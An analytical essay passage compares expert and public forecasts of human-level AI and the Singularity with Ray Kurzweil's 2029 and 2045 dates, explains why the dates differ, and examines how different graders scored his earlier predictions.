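The combined date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, then to 24 and then to 18. Between 2016 and 2022 the wait fell by eight years, six of which were due to time passing. It fell by another 19 years over the next two and a half. The date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from about 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest round.

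Some of this change could come from surveying different people. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2016 and 2022 surveys both went to authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six venues, and the number of replies rose from about 700 to 2,778. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes more generally that a group's forecast can change even if no member has changed their mind.

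Still, the new venues cannot explain the drop from 2047 to 2042, because AI Impacts used six venues in both of those rounds. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is an obvious cause of the biggest drop. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones, so a change of wording is also unlikely to be the explanation.

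*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that put the 50% point at 2060. That survey used an easier standard, machines that could do "every or almost every" human task, so its result should not be added to the same series. Still, it suggests that researchers' views had not changed much by then.

The 2042 figure was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it. The forecast date had moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two survey rounds, so a survey today would probably give an earlier date.

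### The panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and the superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters qualified through an earlier forecasting tournament and the rest through their accuracy on a public forecasting site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the first three surveys, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey, and the written reasons totaled over 460,000 words. That is more thought than most survey respondents give, but it does not make anyone good at forecasting an event with no precedent.

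The panel's standard for AGI is demanding enough to exclude a program that did everything an average office worker does. The system must be on sale to the public and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists forecast whether, and in what year, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Someone can check the answer by counting votes. But the panel might not agree until years after AGI arrives, so the forecast could be somewhat later than a forecast of AGI itself.

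The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%), although journalists can easily report 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is about 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This is a rough figure, since it combines the medians of two separate answers.

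The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure the median expert is, not how far the experts disagree with one another. Their answers to an earlier question show that disagreement better. When asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

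The panel's questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of panelists would say that the world in 2030 most resembled a "rapid" AI scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger wrote that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of that scenario. But an expert could be almost certain that the scenario would not come true and still expect a fifth of colleagues to say it had. A critic pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

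Superforecasters on this panel expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do, with a median of 2047 if it happens, despite their reputation for expecting less change than specialists. They also gave the earliest date for AI succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### Questions closer to the Singularity

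No survey in the table asked for the date of the Singularity. The panel's closest question was about the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. A change as large as the rise of humans would fit most people's idea of a Singularity, although it need not involve Good's self-improving machines or Kurzweil's merger.

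The same 264 panelists answered this question in mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Among them, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small, but new panelists cannot have caused them.

Cybernews asked its 103 researchers when AI would be able to help create a better version of itself, which could then repeat the process with little human involvement. 26% said it already can, 21% expected this within two years, 35% in three to 25 years, and 3% never. Yet only 6% said that superintelligence already exists, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 70% thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. Many of these researchers evidently do not think that self-improvement leads directly to an intelligence explosion, or they count quite modest help from AI as self-improvement.

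The poll's date for AGI is much earlier than AI Impacts' date for HLMI. In total, 47% of the researchers thought AGI already existed or would exist by October 2028, and 66% expected it within five years. But Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which leaves out physical work and cost. The sample is also so small that, even if Cybernews had picked its 103 people at random, the true share who think AGI already exists could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

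Researchers have also studied the intelligence explosion by interviewing people or giving them hypothetical cases. Participants in interviews by Field and colleagues agreed that AI could come to improve itself but disagreed about when. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, who forecast how much progress would speed up if AI reached certain hypothetical results. Such small groups are better for finding out what people disagree about than for settling on a date.

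### Company leaders and sceptics

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the institute's report. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is at the late end of that range. By September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was hinting that the company's new model, Astra, might begin the age of AGI, according to a *Bloomberg* report carried by Insider.gr. A month later, about a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI was already here.

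OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can sensibly aim for a date that it has only a 30% chance of meeting, so we can't infer OpenAI's median forecast from this target. But its willingness to plan around the date is some evidence that its managers think the date possible.

Sceptics are harder to put in a table because they tend to reject other people's dates without giving their own. In the summer of 2026, Gary Marcus answered Altman that the Singularity had not arrived. He had earlier dismissed the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Neither statement rules out AGI in 2035. In the Cybernews poll, only 4% said that AGI is impossible, but 52% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, against 19% who said that current methods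 are enough.

### Kokotajlo, Erdil and Christiano

Kokotajlo's medians are for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone comes well before superintelligence, so his mid-2028 median for it does not by itself imply an early Singularity. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines had become slightly shorter.

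In the November discussion, Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, a scenario much closer to Good's idea. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel's introduction gives Erdil's figure as about 20%, but in the transcript Erdil says 10–20% over the next three years, or until late 2029.

Erdil doubts that there will be what people in the field call a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of computers would stay fixed, and so, roughly, would the supply of real-world data. Better AIs would use these resources more efficiently for AI research, which would produce still better AIs. The loop would have to continue through many factors of ten, until perhaps ten years of progress fitted into six months. He thinks the present evidence is too weak to give this a high probability.

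Kokotajlo's forecast has two steps. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he allows that it may take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot after that. The whole forecast is more likely than not only if the probabilities of the two steps multiply to more than 50%. For example, if he gave a large acceleration a 70% chance once research is automated, he would need more than a 71% chance that automation comes in time.

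Patel expected a debate but found that the two agreed on a lot. Both think even the lower probability is high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, two years earlier than AI Impacts' date for HLMI, so he is a sceptic only by comparison with Kokotajlo. He used to be more cautious, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier forecast for AI that drives large economic growth as at least 30 to 35 years.

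Christiano's one-in-three chance covers only one year and a more extreme event than Kokotajlo's higher estimate. If the chance stayed at one in three for a second year, the chance over both years would be 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. This calculation assumes a year without superintelligence would not change his mind, which is doubtful, but it suggests that his view is closer to Kokotajlo's than to Erdil's.

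### Why the rows cannot be averaged

AI Impacts' survey gives the clearest reason not to average the rows. The same researchers put HLMI at 2042 and the automation of every occupation at 2098. The average, 2070, is not a forecast for either event. Adding the AGI panel or the Automated Coder would mix in more events.

Alexander distinguishes between AI being able to do knowledge work and AI actually doing it, which other forecasters often treat as one event. His median date for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, but he gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within the following ten years. A survey about what AI can do and a survey about what it has changed could therefore produce dates ten years apart, even if all the respondents agreed with him.

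Several rows are also conditional forecasts. The AI Impacts survey asks researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted, and Christiano assumes that nobody slows AI development down. The panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. An average of the rows would omit these conditions and look like an unconditional forecast.

Even the percentages measure different things. The Cybernews figure of 47% is the share of people who picked a given answer, while Kokotajlo's 50% is one person's estimate of a probability. If 47% of researchers say AGI will exist by 2028, none of them has to think the chance is 47%.

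The forecasts were made at different times, and opinion has moved quickly. Around the start of 2026, the risk expert Malcolm Murray said that many people had moved their dates later over the previous year, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. By the spring, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved theirs earlier by about a year and a half.

### Where 2029 and 2045 now lie

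Each forecast can still be compared with each of Kurzweil's two years. The figures below assume that probability rises evenly between the points each source gives.

| Forecast | By 2029 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, HLMI | Just over 10% (2023 answers) | Just over 50% (2024 answers) |
| Panel experts, AGI | Well under 20% | About 30% |
| Panel superforecasters, AGI | No figure | Just under 40% |
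| Cybernews' researchers, AGI | About half of respondents | At least two-thirds of respondents |
| Alexander, 90% of knowledge-work jobs | About 30% | 75% |
| Erdil, full automation | No figure | Over 50% |

Kurzweil's 2029 falls early in the distribution for both large groups, and near the middle for the Cybernews researchers, who answered an easier question. The comparison is fairly close, because his forecast is also about human-level AI. It has no cost requirement, so HLMI is a somewhat harder standard.

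The column for 2045 is less informative because a Singularity date also depends on the expected gap between human-level AI and the Singularity, which Kurzweil puts at sixteen years. Adding his gap to 2042, when AI Impacts' researchers forecast human-level AI, would put the Singularity in about 2058. Adding it to the panel's overall date of about 2057 would put it in about 2073. But someone who expects an intelligence explosion within a year or two of human-level AI could accept the researchers' 2042 and arrive at about 2044. Two people can therefore both say "2045" when one expects human-level AI in 2029 and a slow merger, and the other expects it in the 2040s and a sudden explosion.

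## Why informed people give different dates

People who expect human-level AI in 2029 and people who expect it in the 2040s have usually seen the same machines and read many of the same papers. Their dates differ partly because of how people word the question and who answers it. Self-interest may also matter, although the best-known claim about it has done badly in tests. The rest is real disagreement about the future, mainly about whether AI that helps with AI research will cause a runaway acceleration.

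### The wording of the question

In the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task ("high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI) by 2047, but gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation ("full automation of labor") only by 2116. The 69-year gap is strange because the two events are nearly the same. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them.

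According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and used answers from 1,714 people about HLMI and 774 about full automation. Differences in how cautious the researchers were are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, which must come mostly from the questions. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked each person to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to imagine machines doing everything. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which could also have made its date earlier.

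A smaller change in wording also moved the date. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. One possible cause of the gap is that asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will.

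The survey's lead researcher, Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, published the plain medians from the 2016 round, which show both effects together.

| What AI Impacts asked in 2016 | HLMI | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
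| Chance within 40 years | 30% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 3% |

The median researcher thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was a thousand times more likely within 20 years than the automation of every occupation. Even the answers about HLMI alone conflict. Researchers asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said in 40 years, but those asked how likely it was within 40 years said 30%.

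Many researchers don't seem to have a settled date in mind. They work one out when asked, and the question affects how they do it. Changes between rounds of one survey are therefore more trustworthy than gaps between surveys that ask different questions.

Researchers also underestimate how much they differ. When AI Impacts asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot", although their forecasts varied widely.

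### Who answers and who volunteers

Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on who is asked. Grace reports that in 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. In 2023 the difference was smaller, and researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

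In 2023 only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. AI Impacts kept its invitations vague about the subject so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to reply. It offered everyone $50, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate. It looked for signs that the respondents were unusual and found none large enough to matter much. That is reassuring, but nobody can directly check the opinions of people who didn't answer.

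People who publicly predict a date are a self-selected group. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses the best-known collection of their predictions, a database that two researchers at the Singularity Institute compiled by searching the literature back to 1950. It held 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he took its midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If they dated only superintelligence, or only some partial form of AI, he used that date without adjusting it. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement, since thirty years could be the end of a range or the predictor's best guess. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reanalysis, notes that someone who says "in about 100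 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but the midpoint rule could put them 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive often differed by fifty years or more. They also found that predictions clustered about twenty years ahead. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years after they were made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They saw almost no difference between the two groups, or between either group and the 15 predictions that had already failed, and concluded that expertise had added nothing. They had expected this, because experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody has had such feedback about the arrival of human-level AI.

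The comparison with failed predictions is the weakest part of their case. It includes only 15 failed predictions, and a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which excludes most long-range forecasts. The cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead is better evidence, though they themselves call it weak. One explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is close enough to make a predictor's work seem important and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their career. Kurzweil does not fit this pattern, because he set 2029 thirty years ahead and 2045 forty years ahead and has kept both dates as they approached.

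AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, added some predictions that were missing, and ended up with 65. It then recorded the year from which each person claimed that AI was more likely than not, and divided the predictors more finely. The medians for predictions made since 2000 are:

| Type of predictor | Number of people | Median year |
|---|---|---|
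| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The mix of people within each group may explain why the forecasts of experts and non-experts had looked alike. The experts included researchers trying to build AGI and other AI researchers, whose median date is 18 years later. The non-experts included both very optimistic and very pessimistic people. The groups are small, so the exact years mean little, but the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is plausible. People are more likely to work on AGI if they already think it is achievable soon, so their earlier dates need not reflect better knowledge.

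AI Impacts also compared public predictions with seven surveys and sets of interviews that covered similar kinds of people. Three gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the public predictions, one gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the expected range. AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements do. People with surprising views or a strong agenda have more reason to speak up, so anyone who learns about AI timelines mainly from public statements will probably think researchers expect earlier dates than they do.

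### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had predicted that people would upload their minds to computers. The predicted dates tended to fall around the colleagues' own seventieth birthdays. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine generalized this into the Maes-Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. The law is that people tend to predict a technology they hope for will arrive at the latest date when they could still be alive to benefit from it. If so, a forecast of the Singularity would partly reflect the forecaster's hope of escaping death.

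Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. If the law were right, most of the dates should fall close to the predictor's expected death. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) came within five years of it. If all 55 had been spread evenly across the sixty years around the expected deaths, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the number of years until the predicted date, which is practically zero. Under the law it should be strongly negative, because older people have less time left.

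These results are strong evidence against the law as a general explanation of AI forecasts. They are weaker evidence against Maes's original observation, because she looked at mind uploading, which would save a person's life much more directly than a human-level program would.

Kurzweil is hard to test against the law because he gives two dates. He was born in 1948 and was 57 when he published his 2045 date for the Singularity. An American man of that age could expect to live to about 80, or until roughly 2028. That is very close to 2029, his date for human-level AI, but he would be 97 in 2045, well past the age the law predicts.

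However, Kurzweil does not expect an ordinary lifespan. He has predicted that life expectancy will rise by more than a year annually, which would stop people's remaining years from shrinking as they age. He would then have no expected date of death, and any date he forecast would fall within his lifetime, so the law would not explain why he chose 2045. If he has a personal stake in a date, it is more likely to be the date when medicine starts to extend life that quickly, because he has to survive until then to see anything later.

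If he strongly wanted to live until 2045, that would be a reason to look harder at the assumptions he had to choose, such as the decade he allowed for software and the billionfold threshold, but it would not make his arithmetic wrong.

### Money and reputation

AI companies can gain from early dates because investors pay more for a technology they expect to transform the economy soon. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that shortly before the sale METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a report that Anthropic had commissioned. In it, METR credited AI with much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors.

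But an early date can also cost a company money, because politicians who believe it may restrict the technology. A company that wanted lighter rules would do better to say the danger is far off. In June Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes that any market leader would like its competitors to stop catching up, but says Anthropic's leaders seem sincere because they have worried about dangerous AI for years.

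Reputation can also push a date either way. A forecaster who says "soon" gets more attention, whereas a professor who remembers earlier failed promises may choose a late date to avoid looking foolish. A well-known sceptic who moved their date earlier would have to admit a mistake. Nobody has measured these effects separately. The closest measurement is the ten-year gap between surveys and public statements, but that gap reflects both the incentives of people who speak publicly and how they differ from the people surveyed. We therefore don't know how many years to add or subtract for a forecaster's motive.

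### Whether AI research can feed on itself

The largest factual disagreement is over the step from AI that does AI research to a Singularity. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have been split over it since 2016. In 2023, as in both earlier rounds, the median respondent saw "about an even chance" that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument, as AI Impacts put it, is that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Between 2016 and 2023, the researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but their opinion of this argument barely changed.

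People who expect an intelligence explosion point to how much of the work of developing AI is already done by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff copied snippets of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then began using agents that write and edit whole files. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts a 60% chance on AI being able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, many expect that human-level AIs would then become what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in under a year.

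METR's report for Anthropic is the most direct measurement on this side. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously had in two, and, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with writing code caused 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help. That is a large effect, but it doesn't settle whether progress will run away, which would require AI's help to keep growing fast enough. If the help stayed at the same level, Anthropic would keep making two years' worth of progress every year.

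Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how fast is enough. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing. Better algorithms affect the rate of further discoveries in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, usually for the worse, because researchers find the easy improvements first. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find new improvements. Each effect has an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself, with no additional researchers or computers, if

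(effect of efficiency on discovery) + (effect of efficiency on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on discovery) > 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.5, that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI finds improvements 0.4% faster. The sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82. Each improvement leads to others, but the growth rate falls toward zero. If the 0.4 were 0.7 instead, the sum would be 1.06 and growth would accelerate. AI could be doing a great deal of research in both cases, but Good's argument for an intelligence explosion works only if the sum is above 1.

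Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, a ten-point rise makes research 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require a fourfold increase.

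Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the shortfall is much larger. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 divided by 9). The two calculations may not measure strength in the same way, but they suggest very different waiting times. If the gain is 9% and already rising, as Cunningham and colleagues believe, it could reach 15% within a few years, whereas closing a tenfold shortfall would probably take a breakthrough.

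Neither estimate is firm. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In a note for METR (2026), two of Cunningham's team call their own calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are uncertain partly because published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and partly because AI companies have released no figures for how much computing they use to run AI that does research.

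### Bottlenecks

A loop strong enough to start an acceleration can still weaken later. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by only about half, because the other stage needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", since AI is likely to be better at some parts of the work than at others. AI researchers may also have to wait for computers. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

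Data could be another limit. Programmers can check whether code runs, so AI can generate its own practice problems in coding and mathematics and keep the ones with correct answers. This is harder in fields where nobody can quickly check the result. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, from a broad one that would transform the economy. A narrow acceleration might meet Good's test for the Singularity, so someone who uses that test could date it decades earlier than someone who waits for the whole of society to change.

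Running more copies of an AI may not remove these limits. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that parallel agents finish work sooner but add much less when a problem is too hard for any one of them. He extrapolates very far, from experiments to a billion agents, so his result is better evidence about present methods than about what a billion agents could do if someone found a better way to organise them.

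A small experiment gives the sceptics some support. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then let six AI models try to improve the March 2026 record on a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The task was hard because people had already found so many improvements, but an AI that drove its own progress would face the same difficulty.

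*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed to build each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. That cannot happen if every generation takes at least a month. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and people living through it might not care about the difference. So someone who denies that there will be a mathematical singularity can still expect an early Singularity in Vinge's sense.

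### What would change each side's mind

Naam and other sceptics should move their dates earlier if the productivity gain per index point rises above 15% and stays there. They should also do so if there is evidence that large groups of agents solve problems that small groups cannot, or that each generation of models takes less time to build than the last.

Clark and others who expect a rapid takeoff should move their dates later if AI takes over nearly all the research at a company and progress there does not keep speeding up. A rising share of AI-written code would not justify keeping the earlier dates, because the dispute is about how much each improvement adds to the next. They should also doubt their forecast more if the gains stay confined to coding and mathematics.

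Faster progress alone should not change either side's view much, because the companies are also buying more computers. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which could speed up research without any feedback from AI. The clearest evidence would come from a company whose staff and computing stayed about the same. The sceptics would have few arguments left if its models still improved faster with each generation, but a slowdown as soon as the new chips stopped arriving would be strong evidence that computing had driven the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish figures that would help outsiders estimate AI's contribution without waiting for such a case, including their spending on each part of research and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

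## How accurate Kurzweil's earlier predictions were

Nobody can yet show whether AI research will speed itself up, so people often judge a predicted date by the forecaster's record. Kurzweil's long record includes *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Several people have since graded its predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil gave himself 86% for 2009. Two groups of volunteers who graded the same chapter gave him 42% and 30%, and Dan Luu, working from a different list, gave him 7%. The graders disagreed far more about what Kurzweil's words meant than about what had happened.

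### The gradings

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 looked wrong. According to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%, the figure that admirers and journalists usually repeat.

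Stuart Armstrong, who had studied the database of AI predictions with Sotala, was not satisfied with any existing grading, so he organised his own. He divided the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false (Armstrong, 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). Eighteen people from the forum Less Wrong and a Reddit group on futurology offered to help, and nine did. They produced 531 verdicts, about three per statement. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, graded the statements separately and more harshly.

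*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives less weight to the Youtopia result because the Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to grade, whereas the nine other graders worked through lists in random order. One of the nine graded all 172 statements, supplying a third of the group's verdicts, but giving each grader equal weight changes the totals by only about one percentage point.

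In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the full breakdown of the verdicts, 52% of which were a flat "false". Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions because an article praising the 86% record had cited that list as evidence.

| Graders | What they graded | Scale | Result |
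|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | From correct to wrong, with credit for near misses | 94% correct or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | Much the same | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | Five points, from true to false | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
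| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171 of the same statements | Same five points | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | Same five points | 24% true or weakly true, 67% false or weakly false |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list | Accurate or not | 7% accurate |

Kurzweil and Armstrong counted the predictions in the same chapter of one book and, between them, got totals of 108, 147 and 172. The total, and so any accuracy percentage calculated from it, depends on where the grader decides that one prediction ends and the next begins.

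### One passage, several scores

Kurzweil's passage on wearable computers shows how much a prediction's accuracy score can vary. He wrote that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings" and other ornaments. Computers with sharp screens would range from the size of a ring to that of a thin book. People would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked by a "body LAN", or local network.

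Kurzweil treated this as three predictions. He marked the one about clothing and jewellery correct and the other two essentially correct. He cited music players that clip to sleeves, computers in hearing aids, and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He counted nearly a dozen computers by imagining someone at a desk with a phone, a camera and a printer, and noting that many such devices contain more than one computer. He expected processors with several cores to take the count past a dozen very soon.

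The table divides the passage into six parts and grades each part twice. The grades are illustrative, and some are debatable.

| Part of the prediction | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers come in many sizes and shapes | True | True |
| They are common in clothing | False, because a phone in a pocket is not part of the coat | True, because people carry them in pockets |
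| They are common in jewellery | False | True, because people wear music players as pins |
| Sharp screens go down to the size of a ring | False | True, because some music players are not much larger than a credit card |
| People typically have a dozen computers around them | False | True, if processor cores and the printer count |
| A body network links them | False | True, because a phone can link to an earpiece |

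The same facts can give different accuracy scores for a passage of Kurzweil's predictions about 2009, depending on how strict the grader is and how many predictions they count. A strict grader who treats the passage as one prediction scores it 0 out of 1. If the same grader splits it into six, it scores 1 out of 6, or 17%. A lenient grader gives it 100% either way.

Splitting predictions into separate statements helps a forecaster who attaches safe claims to bold ones, which Rennie thinks Kurzweil does constantly. In one forecast for 2009, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that most local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast scored 50%, though it would have been useless to a traveller in 2009. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because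 if one technology fails to arrive, every statement that depends on it counts as a separate miss.

A sensible test for choosing between these readings, taken from Armstrong's instructions to the volunteers, is whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. An investor would have done well by backing small portable computers, but not computerised earrings. By that test, the passage was right about the direction and wrong about most of the details. Kurzweil has a fair point that "personal computer" should not mean only machines sold under that name. It is harder to accept computers carried in pockets as a success for the prediction, since people could already carry them that way in 1999.

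### Kurzweil's defence of his wording

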